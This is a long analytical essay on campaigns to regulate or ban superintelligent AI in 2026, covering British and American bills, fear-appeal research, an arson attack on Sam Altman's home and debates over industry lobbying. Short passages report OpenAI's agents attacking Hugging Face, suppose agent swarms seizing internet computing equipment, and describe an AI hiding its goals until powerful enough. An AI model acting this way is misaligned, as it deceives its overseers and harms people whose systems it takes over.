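A second coalition appealed to the right. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* describes an open letter asking President Trump to order mandatory safety tests for the most advanced models before release. Humans First, chaired by longtime Tea Party activist Amy Kremer, organised the letter. Bannon signed again, along with dozens of pastors and regional activists and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute. The letter warned of threats to infrastructure, elections, the financial system and the military, and compared the tests to existing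 controls on nuclear material and aircraft. The Decoder's list of dangers does not include job losses, which matter so much to the unions. The demand was narrower than a ban, since a company could release a model that passed the tests. Trump's executive order of June 2026 only set up a voluntary process for sharing models with the government before release.

Campaigners who fear being dismissed can remove most of the substance from a text. The head of CeSIA, a French think tank, gives an example in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. About ten organisations, most of which had publicly called for limits on dangerous AI, prepared a joint submission to an international consultation. They worried that officials would dismiss the whole document if it mentioned a risk the officials didn't believe in, so the final version named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks. CeSIA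 hesitated for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent its own submission, which named the risks.

Campaigners disagree about whether such compromises are worth making. The policy commentator Anton Leicht told Transformer that a popular movement would probably end up dropping existential risk. Restrictions on data centres and child safety laws can attract popular support, but they may do little to prevent a catastrophe. He thinks the community's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy mass campaign could damage both. Alex McCoy, who builds coalitions on the left for Humans First, answers that Congress will pass something about AI anyway, and that the organised groups that take part will shape it. John Sherman, whose group explains the danger to ordinary people, is most worried about extinction but says "we have to take side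 roads to get to the destination".

Sanders's record gives Sherman some support. In March 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a moratorium on AI data centres, an idea popular with people who live near the centres. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by Sanders's office, presented the moratorium as a way to ensure humanity's safety. Within six months Sanders was proposing to ban superintelligence. But he had met Yudkowsky and Soares a month before the moratorium was announced, so the old method of talking privately to powerful people may partly explain that proposal.

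### Briefing legislators

The head of CeSIA divides the work of persuading policymakers into four levels. At level 0, policymakers know that serious people see a big problem. At level 1 they are convinced of it themselves, at level 2 they push for safety measures, and at level 3 they do so even when it does them some harm. By this count, 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023, but only about three had reached level 3.

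The same post argues that the field does too little of this work. It estimates that American AI governance has 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and that most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. It also reports that of the 97 meetings senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023, 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society. The post's author acknowledges having a stake in this conclusion, since CeSIA briefs policymakers for a living. These figures also don't show that more meetings would change votes, because some officials have heard the argument and rejected it.

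ControlAI has pursued this approach most visibly in Britain. More than 125 parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI by the time the Labour MP Alex Sobel wrote an article supporting it. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, one member urged the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international prohibition (Parallel Parliament, 2026). These requests closely match ControlAI's programme, though this doesn't prove that the group supplied them.

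ControlAI and Sobel first tried to amend a cyber security bill. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* proposed adding a last-resort power to shut down data centres, but the government rejected the idea of a kill switch. ControlAI also drafted a complete bill itself, a task that Becker's crusaders usually left to specialists. Sobel introduced it in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an ordinary MP make a short case for a new law.

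Events also helped the campaigners. According to ControlAI, Jacob Coxon published his warning on the day Sobel introduced the bill. On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers, 15 of them former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, called the outcry over Coxon's resignation "a prime opportunity" and added that the group had shared an American draft with congressional offices of both parties.

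### Two bills, two definitions

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft behind Sobel's bill, defines superintelligence by what it could do to the state. An AI system qualifies if it "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can overpower, evade or undermine the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Since the definition doesn't depend on how intelligent the system is in other respects, it avoids a dispute about how to measure intelligence. It also appeals to MPs who see AI mainly as a security matter.

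A regulator would need to act before a finished system showed that it could defeat the army, so the draft also covers "precursors", the resources and abilities that could lead to superintelligence. Large suppliers of computing power would have to keep records of their customers. Developers would have to take precautions against making their systems much better at doing four things without meaningful human direction: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. The draft would also ban the automation of AI research, which the leading companies are openly pursuing, and punish it as severely as building superintelligence.

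The precursors make the bill much broader than its title suggests. If a company's work made a model significantly better at hacking on its own, a court would presume a substantial risk that the work could help create superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that the company had ignored the risk or acted unreasonably. But general-purpose models tend to improve at many tasks together, so a developer might find it hard to improve a programming assistant without also making it better at hacking. Miotti writes that ControlAI's American draft would let other AI development continue. Under the British draft, whether such development could continue would depend heavily on the precautions ministers required.

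Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligent AI outright, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek such a ban. Their early September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The word "match" would have included AI that was only as good as a person. The bill they introduced later that month used a narrower definition, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. It requires AI to surpass human abilities in most fields or be capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

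| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of superintelligence | AI that can seriously damage national security by defeating or evading the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police | AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities in most fields, or that can destroy or disempower humanity |
| Limits on other AI | Precautions against dangerous skills, and a ban on automating AI research | A pause on advanced AI until a new federal department is staffed and has set safety rules |
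| Longest prison sentence | Life | 20 years |
| Status | Introduced on 8 September 2026, with a second reading scheduled for 13 November; no government support | Introduced in the Senate on 23 September 2026 and in the House on 24 September; referred to committees |

The American pause would apply to systems whose training took at least 10²⁵ calculations. Outside researchers estimate that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twice that many. The pause would therefore stop companies from training or even fine-tuning the kind of model that already exists, while the permanent ban would apply to systems that may not be built for years. The bill contains both measures, so a legislator who supports the ban but objects to the pause would have to accept both to vote for it.

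Several employees of AI companies endorsed Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said that an existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" of the present path. The newspaper also said the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will expire and supporters will have to reintroduce it. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of its original sponsors, has asked Democrats to put a ban at the top of their agenda from "day 1".

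The British bill's prospects are no better. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, bills from individual MPs rarely become law and often serve to put pressure on the government. Sobel's bill did put some pressure on the government. Burnham's government refused to back it, but Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers were considering narrower measures against national security risks. On 19 November Ben Lake, a Welsh MP, was due to lead the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI, where he planned to ask for binding rules and international cooperation.

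### Waiting for an accident

Legislators who won't act on a forecast may still act after a disaster. In 2025, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne argued that humanity may need a lasting ban on advanced AI research, but that people are unlikely to support one until AI has visibly hurt somebody. They reasoned that safety work that prevents small accidents may therefore make a catastrophe more likely, and suggested that it might be better to let accidents happen and use them to win a ban.

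Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, object that this strategy would expose people to a much higher chance of serious harm for the sake of a ban that might never come and might prove unnecessary. They doubt that this is morally permissible and note that Cappelen and his colleagues offer no argument that it is.

Their first practical objection is that a useful accident would have to be the right size, which nobody can arrange. If a malfunction kills a few people, companies can describe it as a fault that engineers will fix. If it comes close to wiping out humanity, it may be too late to regain control. A useful accident might also never occur, because a dangerous AI could behave well until it was powerful enough to stop hiding its goals. Finally, campaigners who had done nothing to prevent an accident would have little credibility when they demanded action after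 it.

These objections don't apply to campaigners who try to prevent accidents and then cite the ones that happen anyway. Miotti cited the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, as did ten members of the House of Representatives who asked House leaders to speed up AI bills. That leaves the practical question of whether accidents produce the policy campaigners want.

AI had seemed a minor issue for Andy Burnham when he took office in Britain in July 2026. In late November a cyberattack disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions, and the AI Security Institute sent him a letter about the growing risks. On 30 November he told MPs that the attackers had used AI tools and that AI development was at a "tipping point", according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He promised to make AI the main subject of Britain's year leading the G20, a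 group of the world's largest economies. The journalist Tom Ough, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thought it had taken the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI.

Burnham changed his priorities quickly, but he did not adopt a ban. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims: human control over AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public. An attack by people using AI is also a different danger from an AI that escapes control, and better computer security might seem a sufficient answer to such an attack. The accident drew attention to AI but did not settle what to do about it, much as Sterri and Skjelbred would expect.

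### Waiting for job losses

Sterri and Skjelbred would rather appeal to concern about unemployment. If AI replaced workers quickly in many countries, they argue, unions and small businesses might demand an international ban on advanced AI research, and so protect humanity from extinction largely as a side effect. Mass unemployment is harder than a malfunction to dismiss as a technical fault. Labour movements also have far more members than AI safety groups and some experience of organising across borders.

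The strategy depends on jobs disappearing quickly. If they disappear gradually, some workers will find new ones, governments will buy off others with small concessions, and many of the rest will blame themselves for failing to retrain. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore write that "workers need to feel the pain", and suggest that campaigners might, for a time, have to support faster automation and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as labour protections or a universal basic income.

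Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge that welcoming layoffs as a way to stop AI is "ethically dubious", but consider it less dubious than relying on accidents, because society generally lets firms replace workers with machines. However, people tolerate automation largely because it makes almost everyone richer in the long run, as Sterri and Skjelbred say themselves. Campaigners who want to stop AI can't fully rely on this justification, because a successful ban would also prevent many of those gains.

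There are practical dangers too. Educated people who lose their jobs might be more willing to misuse AI. An economic crisis could bring authoritarian governments to power or increase tensions between states, which would make an international ban harder to agree. AI might also become dangerous before it replaces enough workers to cause a revolt. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that investors need to see profits from each generation of AI before they fund the next, so widespread automation should come first. That may be true of cautious investors, but others may fund years of research in the hope of a much larger reward.

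The plan also needs two groups of campaigners, one to hasten automation and another to organise the workers it hurts. Sterri and Skjelbred recognise that the plan would defeat itself if the workers found out about it, but their journal article has made it public.

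## What alarming messages do to the people who hear them

A warning that AI could kill everyone is a fear appeal, a message that tries to change attitudes or behaviour by describing a threat. Psychologists have tested fear appeals since the 1950s, mostly with messages about health risks such as smoking, cancer and HIV. Far fewer researchers have tested warnings about AI, and the main studies used survey answers and did not measure later behaviour.

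### When fear moves people to act

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, still one of the most widely used theories of fear appeals. According to Witte, people who hear a warning first judge how bad the harm would be and how likely they are to suffer it. If the threat seems serious, they ask whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. If a smoker believes that quitting prevents cancer and that she can manage it, she tries to reduce the danger. But if she thinks she can't quit, she tries to reduce her fear instead, perhaps by avoiding the subject or deciding that doctors exaggerate. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy in Interactive Digital Narrative*, which describes a trial of stories about heavy drinking, calls the first response danger control and the second fear control.

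If Witte is right, a frightening message that offers no remedy could be useless or even backfire. Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, tested this idea by pooling earlier experiments on 248 groups of people, more than 27,000 in all. In each experiment, some participants received a frightening message, while others received a milder one or none. The researchers then compared their attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Tannenbaum and colleagues expressed the difference as

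d = (average with the frightening message − average without it) / standard deviation,

where the standard deviation measures how much individuals differ from one another. The overall effect was 0.29, with a plausible range from 0.22 to 0.35. If people's scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received the frightening message scored higher than about 61 percent of the comparison group. With no effect, that figure would be 50 percent.

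*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) later examined only intentions and behaviour, in 158 comparisons. It reused many of the same experiments, so its results are more a closer look at the evidence than an independent check.

| Kind of message | Effect (d) | Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 0.29 | Tannenbaum and colleagues |
| Assures people that the action works or that they can do it | 0.43 | Tannenbaum and colleagues |
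| Gives no such assurance | 0.21 | Tannenbaum and colleagues |
| Recommends something people do once | 0.43 | Tannenbaum and colleagues |
| Recommends something people must keep doing | 0.21 | Tannenbaum and colleagues |
| States that the action works | 0.35 | Bigsby and Albarracín |
| Does not mention whether the action works | 0.18 | Bigsby and Albarracín |
| Concerns the environment or society | 0.06 | Bigsby and Albarracín |

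These results support a weaker version of Witte's theory. Messages had about twice the effect when they offered a way to avoid the danger, but on average they still had some effect without one. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired.

Making a message more frightening did not clearly help or hurt. In the 21 groups that allowed a fair test, high fear did about as well as moderate fear (d = −0.05), although the plausible range was wide, from −0.34 to 0.24. Nate Soares wants people who expect a catastrophe to say so bluntly, while others prefer milder wording to keep allies. This research does not show that either style persuades more people.

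Bigsby and Albarracín also separated two kinds of reassurance. Telling people that the recommended action works made a difference, but telling them that they could do it did not. Messages that cast doubt on the action did no worse than messages that left the question out, which fits this account badly. But only 17 comparisons involved messages that cast doubt, and the experiments differed in many other ways.

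Researchers still disagree about whether fear appeals are worth using. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while some psychologists think they work only in rare cases. One reason for doubt is that experimenters often measure attitudes or intentions instead of behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found only one study that measured behaviour. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart did not increase tetanus vaccination.

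### Why AI is a harder case than smoking

No ordinary citizen can prevent an AI catastrophe alone, whereas a smoker can protect herself by quitting. Campaigners can ask for something easy, such as signing a petition, and fear appeals are best at promoting one-time acts like this. But it is hard to explain why a petition would stop a company in California or a laboratory in China.

Health campaigners can often skip explaining whether the action they recommend works. Bigsby and Albarracín quote Witte's observation that people who hear nothing about whether an action works fall back on experience and existing beliefs. Most smokers already believe quitting would help them. Nobody has seen a campaign against superintelligence succeed, so an AI warning that offers no credible remedy may do worse than a health warning that also lacks one.

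The low figure for messages about the environment or society also suggests caution, because these topics resemble AI more than dental hygiene does. But that figure comes from only 11 comparisons, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no reliable differences between topics. Fear-appeal research gives campaigners reason to explain how the proposed action would reduce the danger, but they can't use it to predict how many people would then act.

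### Do warnings of extinction crowd out other worries?

Critics such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender argue that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. If they are right, campaigners who frighten people about extinction could also make them less interested in discrimination or exploited workers.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe make people less concerned about AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient analysis after seeing the data. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about its immediate effects on society or its possible benefits. All then reported how concerned they were about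 various risks.

Headlines about catastrophe made participants from the United States and Britain more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Overall, they were much more worried about immediate harms than about catastrophe. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that biased decisions and job losses worried them more than extinction even after they had read the headlines.

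This is good evidence against the simplest version of the critics' argument, in which each person has a fixed amount of worry and worrying about extinction leaves less for other harms. But reading a few headlines is different from living through years of coverage. The critics are also concerned about legislators, journalists and donors, who have to decide what to work on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

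Institutions' actions in late 2023 support both sides. At the Bletchley summit, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with catastrophe-related subjects. That same week, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that also covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs, and ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work that mostly concerned present harms. But nobody knows what governments and foundations would have done without the extinction campaign.

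### Jobs and children before extinction

People can worry about something without being willing to act on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote eighteen messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

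Each person answered fifteen questions. In each, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. This method, which pollsters call maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating every message highly, as they might if they rated each one separately.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups of respondents, although those aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. The messages about children had the most consistent scores, so their success did not depend on a single message. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message about an AI therapist that had made someone doubt what was real.

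The method shows which messages people prefer, but not how persuasive any of them are. All of them might persuade many people, or very few. Nobody in the test had to sign a petition or write to Congress.

The four researchers also have a stake in the subject. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, which promotes AI safety. The others work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They argue from the start that the public needs to be mobilised, and recommend the kind of campaigning that organisations like theirs do. But they share the fear of extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to fail. Hoes and Gilardi, who are university researchers, also found that people cared more about immediate harms.

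Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the weak result. They think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay less attention to dangers they can't connect to their own lives. They acknowledge that they did not test whether any of this happens when people hear about AI.

The first explanation draws on terror management theory, which is about how people defend themselves against the thought of their own death. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several of the theory's predictions and found no support for them. When researchers measured the effect on the same day, messages that used the word "death" had a smaller effect than messages that did not (0.16 against 0.34). But the effect was still positive, and the difference was not reliable by the analysts' test.

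A simpler explanation is that many people think AI is unlikely to cause human extinction, as several surveys cited by Trippenbach and colleagues suggest. In Witte's theory, people who don't think they're at risk have little reason to listen to the rest of a warning. The middling score for weapons of mass destruction also suggests that people don't reject every message about mass death.

Campaigners who emphasize job losses have a different problem. People in focus groups cared a great deal about losing work, but they rarely saw it as a political matter and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. Sterri and Skjelbred worried about the same reaction when they proposed using unemployment to win support for a ban.

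Trippenbach and colleagues hope campaigns about everyday harms will also help prevent catastrophes. For example, a law passed after a teenager's suicide might require companies to test their models before release and let outsiders audit them. Regulators could then use the same powers on more dangerous systems. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 advertisements about children and human relationships would fit this strategy. But Trippenbach and colleagues admit that legislators might stop at age limits for chatbots, which would do nothing about superintelligence.

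### Concern is not the same as salience

Polls about AI measure both concern, which is how worried people say they are when asked about a particular danger, and salience, which is how important they think the issue is compared with other issues. Someone may be very worried about losing control of AI and still choose a candidate because of rent or health care.

According to Trippenbach and colleagues, around 60 percent of people in various polls said they were concerned about losing control of AI, a share that had held steady. But the issue was much less salient. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. They ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, though 57 percent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 percent about its effect on relationships.

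A campaigner who quotes only the 60 percent who fear losing control may exaggerate the political pressure on a legislator. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that lobbyists and officials have more influence over policy when voters care little about an issue.

They also looked at Google searches, a rough measure of what people were thinking about. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement in May 2023, but they remained rare, and the Bletchley summit barely affected them. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager whose parents blamed a chatbot. Search figures rise and fall with the news, and they can't show whether people supported a law. Still, the difference fits the survey results, and one family's loss seems to have interested the public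 in regulation more than warnings from the heads of three AI companies did.

These findings also cast doubt on a claim by David Sacks, an ally of the AI industry who formerly advised President Trump on AI. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, he blamed negative feelings about AI on the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Warnings about extinction may have contributed to those feelings, but people worried more about jobs and relationships, and those worries had other sources, including what people heard from employers and saw their children doing.

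Trippenbach and colleagues finished their survey in October 2025. Their respondents had not yet heard about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face or Jacob Coxon resigning from Anthropic, so the results are a poor guide to opinion after those events. Trippenbach and colleagues note that people judge a danger as more likely when examples come to mind easily. If that applies here, a real attack by AI agents could have made loss of control seem less abstract.

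That prediction needs its own test. Coxon's posts reached a huge number of people, but many of them may have forgotten the warning within a week. A pollster would have to repeat the earlier question in the same words to show that concern had risen, and would also have to let people choose among AI and other problems to show that salience had.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Alarm can also have consequences that campaigners don't want. Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set a gate on fire, but security staff put out the flames and nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters soon afterwards.

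According to the federal complaint, Moreno-Gama travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman, and later tried to break the glass doors at OpenAI with a chair (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). Police found kerosene, a lighter and a document called "Your Last Warning", in which he argued against AI, called for the killing of AI executives and investors, and listed names and addresses. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he also wrote of humanity's "impending extinction".

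These are allegations, and the law presumes him innocent. On 5 May he pleaded not guilty in a state court to attempted murder and attempted arson. WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026) quotes his lawyer, Diamond Ward, who attributed his actions to "a mental health crisis and not any desire to harm". She also said that he had been publicly advocating peaceful measures against the dangers of AI. His parents said he had recently begun to have mental health problems, and the judge granted Ward's request for an evaluation. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that in July a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing, at which prosecutors must show they have enough evidence for a trial.

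If the document is genuine, it is strong evidence that its author feared extinction and gave this as a reason for violence. It can't show how much his mental state contributed. The prosecution and the defence may both be partly right, since a person in a crisis can act on a belief he also held when he was well.

After the attack on Sam Altman's house, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". Altman suggested in a post that a critical profile of him in *The New Yorker* might have played a part, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026). He also wrote in the post that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified".

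Lehane's claim has some support. A Substack account in Moreno-Gama's name had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so he may well have taken some of his ideas from the campaign. But showing that its rhetoric caused the attack would require reason to think he would not have turned to violence without it. Millions of people have heard similar warnings, and we can't tell from a single attack whether those warnings make violence more likely. Lehane also works for a company that many campaigners want to restrain, which gives him a motive to blame them.

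Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that their book asks governments to act, by force if necessary, which is different from telling a reader to attack an executive. Critics can reply that if a writer tells a large audience that a few companies are about to kill everyone, some readers may decide they can't wait for governments.

Even if a warning contributed to the attack, the campaigners were not necessarily wrong to give it, because a true warning can still lead an unstable person to do something terrible. But campaigners control how they describe their opponents and what they ask people to do. They can avoid presenting executives as murderers and say clearly that violence is wrong.

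Witte's theory also suggests that campaigners who stress how close the catastrophe is should explain what ordinary political action can still achieve. A person who is terrified and believes that every lawful remedy has failed has lost the main reason to choose a lawful one. Researchers have measured only whether people follow a message's advice, so no fear-appeal experiment has shown that this precaution keeps a rare listener from committing violence that nobody recommended.

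## Who gains from the alarm, and who pays to oppose it

In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a US government body, to review proposed regulations. He wanted to get rid of costly rules and was surprised that some of the companies paying for them were afraid he would succeed.

In his 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle argued that a rule is easiest to pass when some of its supporters have moral reasons and others stand to profit. His example was the laws in some American states that made bars and liquor stores close on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because they had no legal competitors that day. In his account, the Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to vote for the rule, and the bootleggers spend some of their expected profits on politics.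 The two groups don't have to meet or agree about anything else.

Sixteen years later, Yandle added in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that bootleggers care more about the details of a rule than its principle. Many Baptists would have welcomed a ban on drinking on Sundays, but it would have ruined the bootleggers' best day for sales. He also described how logging limits meant to protect the northern spotted owl closed more than five million acres of federal forest in the early 1990s, while the timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on only 320,000 acres of its own land. Lumber prices soared, and Weyerhaeuser's quarterly profit rose 81 percent from a year earlier, though this gain doesn't show that the owls were safe without the rule.

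### Which AI rules a company might want

In AI, the Baptists are the people who fear a catastrophe, and the possible bootleggers are companies that would profit from a rule they propose. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI asked a Senate committee for an agency that would license powerful AI systems and could take the licences away. Microsoft also supported licensing, and Google called more generally for regulation.

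In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Yandle allowed that Altman's motive for the request might be altruistic ("who can know?"), but thought that OpenAI could gain by helping to set the standards for everyone else. A licence can also protect large companies by being expensive. If it costs $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion pays 0.1 percent of its revenue, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million pays half.

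Legislators can exempt small companies. Lawfare describes AI bills that apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, though start-ups dispute that this spares them the burden. Other demands would help or hurt a leading company in different ways.

| Demand | How a leading AI company might gain | How it might lose |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for powerful systems | Smaller rivals can't afford them | It could lose its own licence |
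| One federal law that overrides state laws | It has fewer and perhaps weaker rules to follow | The federal law could turn out stricter |
| An agreed slower pace | It keeps its lead | It earns less from new models |
| A ban on superintelligence | Hardly at all | It can't build the product it is working towards |

### The case that extinction talk is good for business

Some critics go further than Yandle and argue that companies profit from the fear itself, whatever rules follow. Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decision-making, compared AI companies with cigarette makers in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (2026). In December 1953, tobacco executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Other industries later copied them. AI executives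 instead announced that their own product might wipe out civilisation.

One possible reason AI companies warn about their own products is that the warnings also advertise them. A customer who hears that a program might outwit humanity will probably assume that it can do routine office work. In a 2021 essay, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel called this kind of warning "criti-hype": critics accept a company's inflated claims about its product, turn the promised benefits into dangers, and so spread the exaggeration. *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, in The Indian Express, quotes Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, asking, "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" Huang accused AI companies of deliberately stressing security problems because they planned to sell security products.

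In 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, politicians were discussing documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. Kayser-Bril's main argument is that talk of extinction made these problems look small and let companies claim that only they could control what they had made. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning about extinction and seconds later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed.

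If both arguments are right, a company can warn about a remote danger, look responsible and powerful, and then help write rules that its smaller competitors struggle to meet. This doesn't require a conspiracy, and Kayser-Bril thinks executives more likely noticed how well the story worked than agreed on it in secret.

### Where the charge holds and where it fails

Eliezer Yudkowsky was warning about superintelligence more than a decade before OpenAI had a product to sell. The companies therefore did not invent the fear, though they can still exploit it.

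If the alarm is an industry campaign, it is harder to explain why it would demand an end to the industry's main project. MIRI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute all want to prohibit superintelligence, which would hurt the leading companies as a ban on Sunday drinking, rather than Sunday sales, would hurt bootleggers. Kayser-Bril points out that Elon Musk signed the 2023 call for a pause and then ignored it. That is a fair criticism of Musk, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic never signed the letter.

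A reputation for danger can also hurt a company. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to suspend its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided it had similar capabilities.

Companies often tell politicians the opposite. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 news articles for signs of capture and found 249 instances. Capture happens when public bodies come to serve the companies they should be regulating. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape and that the national interest requires less of it. The study catalogued tactics without measuring how well they worked, but the tactics look more like ordinary lobbying than a campaign of alarm.

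*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, an interview study of 17 policy experts, gives the critics more support. The experts were mostly worried that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favours some goals over others. Fifteen of them named agenda-setting as a channel of influence. A company that persuades officials to work on extinction instead of discrimination would be setting the agenda. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that the public's attention doesn't shift in the same way.

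The charge is therefore strongest against a particular company that asks for a particular rule, and weakest as an explanation of the whole movement.

### Anthropic in both roles

Anthropic is the hardest company to classify. Its founders left OpenAI promising to be more careful than their rivals. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, its early investors included Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who are also among the AI safety community's most influential donors. If regulation helps Anthropic, some of the people who funded the campaign to regulate AI could profit. Anthropic has replied that good governance requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself.

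In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of more AI, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed three steps:

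- **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts would get access like that of employees, so that they could check a company's safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones and try to verify compliance.

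Amodei did not want to halt training. He said he had seen little sense in a pause in 2023 because the models of the time were too simple to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Studying them, he said, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Sceptics may notice that he changed his mind when his company was ahead.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made that point while accepting that Amodei means what he says. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf thought all three steps would benefit Anthropic. He was especially doubtful about the evaluators. Banks have supervisors on their premises because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator at Anthropic would sit beside people with the same skills and far higher pay,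 and would sooner or later apply for a job there. Karpf compared the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

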